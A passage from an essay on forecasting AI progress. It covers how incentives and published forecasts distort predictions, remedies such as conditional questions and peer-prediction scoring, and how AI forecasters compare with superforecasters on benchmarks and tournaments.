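Money and reputation can distort forecasts. An AI company may attract investors by predicting rapid progress, while an academic who predicts an upheaval that doesn't come may look foolish. Prizes can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose 11 people forecast an event that all of them think has a 5% chance, and only the best score wins, with ties sharing the prize. If everyone says 5%, each receives one-eleventh of the prize. If one of them says 0% instead, that person has a 95% chance of winning all of it. Paying everyone according to a proper scoring rule removes this incentive, but for rare events it barely rewards accuracy. At $1,000 per Brier point, answering 1% instead of 5% costs a forecaster $1.60 on average, too little to justify an hour's work on the forecast.

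A forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose a government would face a 10% risk of a dislocation if it did nothing, and its precautions remove half a percentage point of risk for every point in the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 10%, the risk falls to 5% and the forecast is too high. If she publishes 5%, the risk is 7.5% and the forecast is too low. The only figure that stays correct after publication is the solution to

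p = 10% − 0.5p, so p = 6.7%

Nobody knows how a government will react, so it is more useful to publish two forecasts, one assuming the precautions are taken and one assuming they are not.

### Which remedies help?

*Short-run signposts* provide results within months. The institute's panel, for example, forecasts METR's time horizons, so analysts can soon see whose forecasts are too high or too low. Steinhardt's improvement between contests suggests that people can learn from this kind of feedback. But someone may predict time horizons perfectly and still be wrong about whether longer horizons lead to a jump.

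More tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

*Conditional questions* address the links themselves. METR and the institute asked participants to forecast AI acceleration and its effects on society, assuming various hypothetical evaluation results. Comparing their answers can show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. But most such questions are never scored, because their conditions are not met. If each condition has a 5% chance of being met, about five of 100 independent questions can be scored, and respondents have little reason to think hard about the rest.

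Conditional questions whose conditions are more likely to be met would help. For each new ECI record in 2027, a panel could ask whether a rival will match it within six months if the new model is at least three months ahead of the trend. That condition might be met several times during the year. The answers would test beliefs about how quickly rivals catch up, the main uncertainty in L, but in an ordinary market rather than one in which AI does the research.

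*Scoring forecasters against each other* removes the wait for an outcome. Each person predicts what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and the organisers can pay the winners as soon as both groups have answered. This encourages effort on questions that won't resolve for decades. It works only if careful thought is the easiest way to guess what other careful people will say. If everyone knows that the last panel's median was 2%, for example, a forecaster with good evidence for 10% will still do best by answering 2%. The method can make a group's estimate more considered, but it can't show that the estimate is right. Readers may also mistake a prediction about a panel for a prediction about the world, as with the misreported 23%.

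AI forecasters are cheap enough to use on thousands of questions. As of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on one benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that such comparisons set a single model against the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. GPT-4.5 is also an old model now.

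Rankings also need care, because entrants may answer only some of the questions, as most did in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. A bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered at least three quarters of the questions, which is slightly below the middle. There is also a dispute over how superforecasters' views on when AI will overtake the best humans were reported. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's summary made them sound more bullish than they were in the full report.

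For a dislocation, an AI forecaster's main advantage is consistency. A researcher can give it the same question in a hundred formats and measure how much the answer changes, or check that its probability for J and L together never exceeds its probability for J. She can also test it on hundreds of unrelated rare events, far more than the 73 in the example above, and correct it if events it gives a 1% chance happen 5% of the time. Asking a hundred copies to forecast a dislocation would add much less, because they were trained on the same texts, including the human forecasts described here. A correction based on rare strikes, storms and election results also may not apply to an unprecedented event.
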